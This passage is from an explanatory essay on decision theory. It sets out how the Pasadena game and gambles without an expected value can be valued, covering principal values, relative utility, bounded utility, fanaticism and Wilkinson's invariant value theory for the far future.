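Each loss is now slightly smaller than the gain it used to cancel, so it enters the sum first. The total keeps moving between about 0 and about 1, so the shifted game has no principal value. This is a serious defect because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, and moving it shouldn't change whether a gamble has a value.

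Easwaran therefore restricts the proposal to gambles with stable tails. For some small number ε, the following difference must shrink to zero as n grows, where P(|X| > n) is the probability of a payoff larger than n in size:

(n − ε) × P(|X| > n − ε) − (n + ε) × P(|X| > n + ε)

In the symmetric game, n × P(|X| > n) drops from about 4 to about 2 as n passes 1,024, and it drops the same way at every larger payoff size, so the game fails the condition and gets no value. In the gamble built from Pasadena's weighted payoffs, the quantity stays close to 1, so that gamble passes. Easwaran proved that when a gamble has stable tails, adding one unit to every payoff raises its principal value by exactly one unit.

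Stability removes an objection to principal values but gives no positive reason to choose by them. The long-run argument doesn't give one either, since the average payoff over repeated plays may never settle. Meacham reports that Easwaran is agnostic about choosing by principal values for lack of a principled argument. Meacham finds the proposal plausible and adds it to quantile matching. The combined view ranks the Pasadena game above a sure 0, but Meacham allows that a sceptic could keep quantile matching on its own.

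### The long-run difference between two gambles

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine weak expectations with Colyvan's relative expectation theory by taking the weak expectation of the state-by-state difference between two gambles. Colyvan's rule could not rank St Petersburg against a game that pays the St Petersburg payoff plus the Pasadena payoff. The combined method ranks the second game higher by ln 2. It also gives a value to a single gamble by comparing it with an option that pays 0 in every state.

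The combined rule also works for Altadena and Pasadena on separate coins. Over many plays, the average difference is Altadena's average minus Pasadena's, which is very likely to be near 1.69 − 0.69 = 1. The rule still can't compare Petrograd and St Petersburg on separate coins, because their averages both grow without limit and the difference between them never settles.

Vallentyne and Lauwers give a range instead of a number to gambles whose cut-off expectation keeps moving within limits. They change the signs of Pasadena's payoffs so that the running total keeps swinging between 0 and 1, and assign the resulting game the interval [0, 1]. The lower end is the highest number that the long-run average is almost sure not to fall below, and the upper end is the lowest number that it is almost sure not to exceed. A gamble with the interval [4, 5] is between 1 and 3 units better than one with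 [2, 3]. The intervals alone cannot rank a gamble with [3, 10] against one with [4, 6]. Every gamble has an interval, but the symmetric St Petersburg game's runs from minus infinity to infinity, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to play.

### Measuring one gamble against another

Bartha's theory began as a treatment of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007), Bartha replaces the utility of an option with a ratio. For options with finite values, the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base point Z that is no better than either, is

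U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

The coin bet that pays 10 or −4 is worth 3. Measured against a sure 4, with a sure −4 as the base point, it scores (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 7/8, so the chooser is indifferent between the coin bet and a gamble with a 7/8 chance of 4 and a 1/8 chance of −4. The ratio doesn't depend on the utility scale, so it stays at 7/8 if every utility is doubled or increased by 5.

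The ratios obey an averaging rule. If a mixture gives A with probability p and A′ otherwise, then

U(mixture, B; Z) = p × U(A, B; Z) + (1 − p) × U(A′, B; Z).

For the coin bet, winning 10 scores 14/8 and losing 4 scores 0, and the average of the two is again 7/8.

The ratio can also be infinite. A is infinitely good relative to B if the chooser prefers any chance of A, however small, with Z otherwise, to having B for certain. Suppose someone considers St Petersburg infinitely good relative to a sure 10, with a sure 0 as the base point. The standard rule ranks a half chance of playing St Petersburg equally with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Measured against St Petersburg, the first scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 and the second scores 1/100, so the half chance ranks higher. In the Wager, the same reasoning ranks betting on God above tossing a coin to decide whether to bet.

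Bartha shows that a chooser has such ratios whenever their preferences meet the standard axioms other than Continuity. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A chooser who would give up a sure 10 for any positive chance of St Petersburg, but not for a zero chance, violates Continuity because no chance of St Petersburg is exactly as good to them as the 10.

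The base point matters more when values can be infinite. Measured from a sure 0, Petrograd scores 1 relative to St Petersburg, even for someone who prefers Petrograd. That person would still rather have St Petersburg for certain than a 99.99% chance of Petrograd and nothing otherwise. Bartha recognises that the best option must have a top score from a given base point, but that a top score doesn't guarantee an option is best. Moving the base point can reveal differences that these scores miss, even among games with no expected value. For example, suppose a game pays two units more than Pasadena in every state. With Pasadena as the base point, someone who is indifferent between Altadena and an even chance of Pasadena or the two-unit game gives the two-unit game a utility of 2 relative to Altadena, without having to give any of the three games a value of its own.

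### What the ratios leave to the chooser

Relative utility theory yields no verdict until someone supplies further preferences, and Meacham cites Colyvan and Hájek's discussion of this limitation. Pasadena's payoffs and probabilities do not determine its relative utility. With a sure −1 as the base point, a player who would swap Pasadena for a sure 0.69 gives it a utility of about 0.85 relative to a sure 1, while a player who would swap it only for a sure 100 gives it 50.5. Both players can satisfy Bartha's axioms. By Fine's theorem, so can a player who ranks Pasadena above Altadena, unless we add dominance as a requirement.

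Anyone who wanted advice about the Pasadena game will find this unsatisfying, but Bartha has a reasonable defence. Standard decision theory also derives utilities from preferences, and Bartha presents the ratios as a way to represent and rationalise preferences the chooser already has. In Pascal's case, the task is to show that someone who would stake any worldly good on a chance of salvation can do so coherently, not to persuade everyone else to do the same. Meacham therefore treats Bartha's project as different in kind from one that derives prescriptions from payoffs and probabilities alone.

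The theory can also rank some options without first assigning a value to the Pasadena game. Suppose pizza is worth 5 and Chinese food is worth 4, and each brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the Pasadena game instead of the meal. Under the averaging rule, the Pasadena game contributes the same amount to both scores, so pizza scores higher whatever that amount is. Pizza is obviously the right choice, but the standard rule gives no answer.

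If the chances differ, the chooser has to say more about what the Pasadena game is worth. Suppose Chinese food brings a two-in-a-thousand chance of Pasadena and pizza still brings one in a thousand. A player who values the game at v should then prefer pizza if v is below 1,003. A player who accepts Easwaran's value of ln 2 therefore orders the pizza. Bartha's axioms also allow a player to value the game at 2,000 and order the Chinese food. Ruling that out requires an argument about what the game is worth, such as the long-run argument.

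## Unbounded utility, fanaticism and the far future

The Pasadena game lacks an expected value only because its payoffs grow without limit. If no outcome could be better than G or worse than −L, the probability-weighted gains could sum to at most G and the weighted losses to at most L, so every gamble would have an expected value. One solution is therefore to hold that utility is bounded.

### Putting limits on utility

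Suppose that no outcome is worth more than 8 or less than −8. Pasadena's first five payoffs fall within these limits and contribute 0.783. From toss 6 on, every loss counts as −8 and every gain as 8, which adds −8/64 + 8/128 − 8/256 + ... = −0.083. The game is then worth 0.70. Other limits give other values:

| Largest gain | Largest loss | Expected value of Pasadena |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.70 |
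| 8 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 |

Bounding utility therefore guarantees an expected value, but that value depends on the limits chosen. A player who can buy a turn for 0.75 should refuse under the first pair of limits and accept under the second.

Another drawback of a hard limit is that it makes a gain of a million no better than a gain of 8. Sprenger and Heesen avoid this by letting utility rise with every extra dollar toward a ceiling it never reaches, so Altadena still ranks above Pasadena. They also consider bounded utility more realistic, since 10^100 dollars would buy nothing useful that 10^50 dollars would not. They add that someone with unbounded utility would swap a long and happy life for a gamble that offers a 1 in 10^100 chance of something better and otherwise takes away everything they value.

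"Making Ado Without Expectations" also uses bounded utility to explain why ln 2 seemed a sensible price for the Pasadena game. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars, and several people with different bounded utilities can each buy the average payoff of n plays. For large n, this average is close to ln 2 dollars, except with some small probability ε. If everyone's utility stays between −C and C, these exceptions can change a person's expected utility by at most 2Cε, however large the payoffs are. As n grows, ε shrinks to zero, and the price each person would pay approaches ln 2 dollars, or about 69 cents. The theorem therefore explains the appeal of weak expectations, but it doesn't support using them for a single play, where the price depends on how each person values very large gains and losses.

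Hájek dislikes bounding utility. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that we can usually say where a bounded quantity stops and why, as with probability, which stops at 1, but that this is much harder to do for utility. He would rather accept that the St Petersburg game is infinitely good. A version capped at 10 tosses is worth 10, one capped at 11 is worth 11, and so on, and the full game is better than all of these.

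Bounds on utility look least plausible when many lives are at stake, because each extra person seems to count as much as the last. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, showed that a theory that adds up value across people and bounds the utility of the total can recommend a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some. For example, suppose a total benefit of T has utility T/(T + 100), which never reaches 1. One policy gives 100 people a benefit of 1 each if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. Another gives the same benefit to 49 of them, drawn by lot. Everyone has a 50% chance of benefiting from the first policy and a 49% chance from the second, but the theory recommends the second because its expected utility is 49/149, or about 0.33, compared with 1/2 × 100/200 = 0.25 for the first.

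### Ignoring small probabilities

A chooser could instead leave utility unbounded and ignore states that are too unlikely to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Nicolas Bernoulli and lists Smith and Monton among its recent defenders. If we ignore every state less likely than 1/10, only the Pasadena game's first three states remain, and the game is worth 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83. If we ignore only states less likely than 1/20, the fourth state counts too and the value falls to 0.58, but nothing about the game favours either threshold.

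The value also depends on how finely we describe the states. Suppose the player tosses a second coin that has no effect on the payoff. Each state splits into two that are half as likely, so the two states where the first heads comes on toss 3 now have a probability of 1/16 each. The 1/10 threshold removes them, and Pasadena's value drops from 0.83 to 0.5. We could merge states with the same payoff, but the problem would return if the second coin changed each payoff by a tiny amount.

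Sprenger and Heesen raise a related objection to weak expectations. The average of many plays is close to ln 2 except in improbable cases, so ln 2 can guide a choice only if we may ignore those cases. But if we may ignore any improbable set of outcomes, we can get any value we like. In a single Pasadena game, the losses from toss 21 on have a combined probability below one in a million, and so do the gains. The game becomes infinitely good if we ignore those losses and infinitely bad if we ignore those gains. Sprenger and Heesen reply to the suggestion that we must treat gains and losses alike by saying that it assumes one way of leaving out outcomes is privileged, which is the point in dispute.

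For everyday decisions, Hájek recommends giving such games a probability of exactly zero or ignoring them, and admits that this is dogmatic.

### Fanaticism

Without some limit on utility or on the probabilities that count, maximising expected value leads to fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines this as the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble on it better. A gamble that pays U with probability p and nothing otherwise has an expected value of p × U, so it beats a sure u whenever U is greater than u/p. With a sure 100 and a one-in-a-billion chance, any payoff above 100 billion is enough. If utility could never exceed 10,000, no payoff would be enough, because the gamble's expected value would be at most 0.00001. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call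 the view recklessness and show that maximising expected value implies it exactly when value has no upper limit.

Most people find fanaticism hard to accept, but Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting it also has consequences that are hard to accept. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is below one in 10^21. Someone who doesn't prefer the last ticket to the first must either refuse a swap at some point, however much larger the next prize is, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. Someone with bounded utility will refuse at some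 point, because once a prize's utility is close to the upper bound, ten times as many years can add almost nothing.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* responds that some arguments for fanaticism work only against the less plausible versions of the moderate view, and that the others raise problems for fanatics too. This weakens the case for fanaticism but doesn't make it easier to say which of the devil's swaps to refuse.

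### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that gambles without an expected value are a practical problem for anyone who holds three moral views: that a life counts equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, that an outcome is better if it contains more total value, and that the best option has the highest expected total. If the total value of the future has no expected value, these views imply that no option is ever better than any other.

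The simplest argument is that someone might one day play the Pasadena game for moral stakes, and that even a small chance of this leaves the whole future without an expected value. Wilkinson doesn't rely on it, because we may simply know that nobody ever will. The main argument uses a model of how life might spread:

1. Choose a date so remote that present evidence supports no specific predictions about what happens after it. There is some chance that life survives until then.
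2. After that date, life exists in separate settlements. The expansion of the universe carries them so far apart that a disaster in one cannot affect the others.
3. In any period, each settlement has the same chance of dying out, and at least as great a chance of founding a new one.
4. The amount of value, good or bad, is proportional to the number of years that all the settlements last, added together. The average year is equally likely to be good or bad.

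The more settlements there are, the less likely they all are to die out, so immensely long and populous futures keep a substantial probability. Wilkinson approximates the result with the Aquila game, which can pay any amount v, positive or negative. Its probability density is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. For large payoffs, quadrupling the size only halves the chance of a larger one. If we sort the gains into bands, each starting at four times the size of the last, each band adds about twice as much to the expected value as the one before. The gains therefore have an infinite sum, and so do the losses.

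Wilkinson argues that any probability of the model being right leaves the future without an expected value. Growth on this scale may be physically impossible, or some catastrophe could destroy every settlement at once, but Wilkinson replies that we don't know this. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, or the reverse, the result is a skewed Aquila game, which has no expected value either.

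The model also has a technical weakness, because it produces tails like Aquila's only if settlements die out and found new ones at exactly the same rate. If founding is twice as frequent as dying out, a settlement's line has an even chance of lasting forever, which would make the total infinite, and Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside. If the rate of dying out exceeds the founding rate by d per year, each initial settlement leads to an expected total of 1/d settlement-years, which is finite. But uncertainty about the rates can make the expected total infinite again. For someone who considers every d between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected total is the average of 1/d over that range, which is infinite.

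### Five test choices

Wilkinson proposes five choices that any replacement for expected value should handle. The table shows how two existing rules handle them. The version of relative expectation theory used here matches outcomes by rank.

| Choice | Difference between the options | Relative expectations | Weak expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None, as when choosing a breakfast cereal | Equally good | No answer |
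| Improving the present | One adds the same benefit to every outcome, such as a life saved today | Ranks it higher | No answer |
| Improving the future | One makes it likelier that life after the remote date is good | Ranks it higher | No answer |
| Reducing extinction risk | One gives a higher chance of an Aquila game instead of 0 | No answer | No answer |
| Several changes at once | Any mixture of the last three | No answer | No answer |

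Weak expectations fail every test because the average payoff over many Aquila games never settles. For it to settle, the size of a payoff times the chance of a larger one would have to shrink to zero as the size grows, but this product doubles whenever the size quadruples. Relative expectations fail the last two tests because changing the chance of playing the game leaves both infinite gains and infinite losses in the difference between the options.

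It may be tolerable for a rule not to rank the Pasadena game against a sure 0, but it is harder to accept a rule that leaves open whether preventing human extinction would be good.

### Cutting equal chances from both ends

Wilkinson's solution is invariant value theory. A gamble's invariant value is found by ordering its outcomes from worst to best, cutting off a probability ε at each end, and taking the limit of the expected value of what remains as ε shrinks to zero. The symmetric Aquila game has an invariant value of 0, because every remaining gain has a matching loss. The rule agrees with weak expectations wherever they exist, so Pasadena is again worth ln 2. If neither of two gambles has an invariant value, a chooser can still subtract one from the other, quantile by quantile, before taking the limit. With this addition, the rule handles all five tests.

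A simpler game has the same kind of tails. The player wins with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4, and either way the chance that the amount exceeds v is 1/√v for any v above 1. Call this the 60–40 game. If w is the chance of winning and l the chance of losing, cutting ε from each end leaves an expected value of

(w² − l²)/ε − (w − l).

For the 60–40 game this is 0.2/ε − 0.2, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the game is better than any sure amount.

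One could object that equal cuts are arbitrary. If we cut three times as much probability from the top as from the bottom, the 60–40 game becomes infinitely bad. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts make every symmetric gamble worth its midpoint, as anyone attracted to expected value should want. That is a good reason to treat the two tails alike, but it doesn't show that a gamble with such tails must have a value.

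A more serious objection is that the rule violates Independence. The 60–40 game is better than a sure 0, so Independence requires a half chance of the game to be better than a half chance of 0 when the other half is the same. Let the other half be a 20–80 game, which the player wins with probability 0.2. The first mixture, of the 60–40 and 20–80 games, is a 40–60 game, which comes to −199.8 with cuts of one in a thousand. The second, of a sure 0 and the 20–80 game, comes to −149.7, and its lead over the first grows without limit as the cuts shrink. Under the rule, then, replacing the sure 0 with a better game makes the mixture worse. The ranking reverses if we cut by payoff size instead, as in Easwaran's principal values. Leaving out gains and losses larger than a million gives about −200 for the first mixture and −300 for the second.

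Wilkinson replies that no decision theory can keep Independence in such cases without violating some other very plausible condition. Even if that is true, violating Independence is awkward for a theory meant to guide choices, because whether it is worth replacing extinction with a probably good future can then depend on what would happen in unrelated cases where neither occurs.

### Why slight changes in probability win

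Suppose we can either add a sure benefit to every outcome of the 60–40 game or raise the chance of winning by one percentage point. The table shows what the better odds are worth:

| Cut from each end | 60–40 game | 61–39 game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 199.8 | 219.8 | 20 |
| One in a million | 200,000 | 220,000 | 20,000 |
| One in a trillion | 200 billion | 220 billion | 20 billion |

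A sure benefit of 1,000 adds almost exactly 1,000 in every row, so the better odds overtake it by the second row. They eventually overtake any finite benefit. An improvement of one in a billion would too, but it would take smaller cuts. Wilkinson shows that the same holds for a slight rise in the probability of playing a positively skewed Aquila game at all. If the future resembles such a game, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is better than saving any finite number of people alive today.

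Wilkinson calls this surprising and counterintuitive. It also follows from principal values and from Meacham's extension of them, and Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value can avoid it. Extending expected value can therefore restore rankings but also produce fanatical verdicts.

The result depends on the model of the future. Wilkinson points out that the right model might have an ordinary expected value, or that the plausible models together might be too badly behaved even for invariant values. The ranking is also extremely sensitive to our estimates. If we revised our estimate of a project's effect on the odds from one in a billion better to one in a billion worse, the project would go from outweighing every finite harm to being worse than any finite loss. Our knowledge of the distant future is not nearly precise enough to justify confidence in such a ranking.

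### Changing the attitude to risk

Someone who wants to avoid these verdicts could give up risk neutrality, the view that a gamble is exactly as good as its average payoff. They might instead maximise the expected cube root of the total, with negative roots for negative totals. A total of 1,000 scores 10, and a total of a million scores only 100. The 60–40 game has an expected score of 0.6 and the 61–39 game has 0.66, so a large enough sure benefit outweighs the better odds. Square roots would not be enough, because the expected gains and losses would still be infinite. The cube-root rule settles all five test choices.

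Cube roots don't help with every gamble, though. For any score that grows without limit, one can design a game whose payoffs grow fast enough to bring the problem back. The chooser also remains fanatical, but requires larger prizes. A bounded score would solve both problems, but it would face the objections to bounded utility.

The treatment of losses is just as troubling. For the Aquila game's losses to have a finite expected score, each further loss must count for less than the last, which encourages gambling with disasters. With cube roots, a 49% chance of losing 8,000 lives scores −9.8, while a sure loss of 1,000 lives scores −10, so the chooser prefers the gamble.

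Wilkinson adds that there is no independent reason to adopt the particular attitude to risk that these cases require. It may differ from the chooser's own, and it seems wrong to choose an attitude to risk by working backwards from the hardest cases instead of starting with simple ones. Arguments such as John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining individual preferences also favour risk neutrality in moral choices.

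Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. If so, two people who agree on every probability and on the value of every possible future could still reasonably disagree about whether to give up a large benefit today for a tiny improvement in the odds of a better future.
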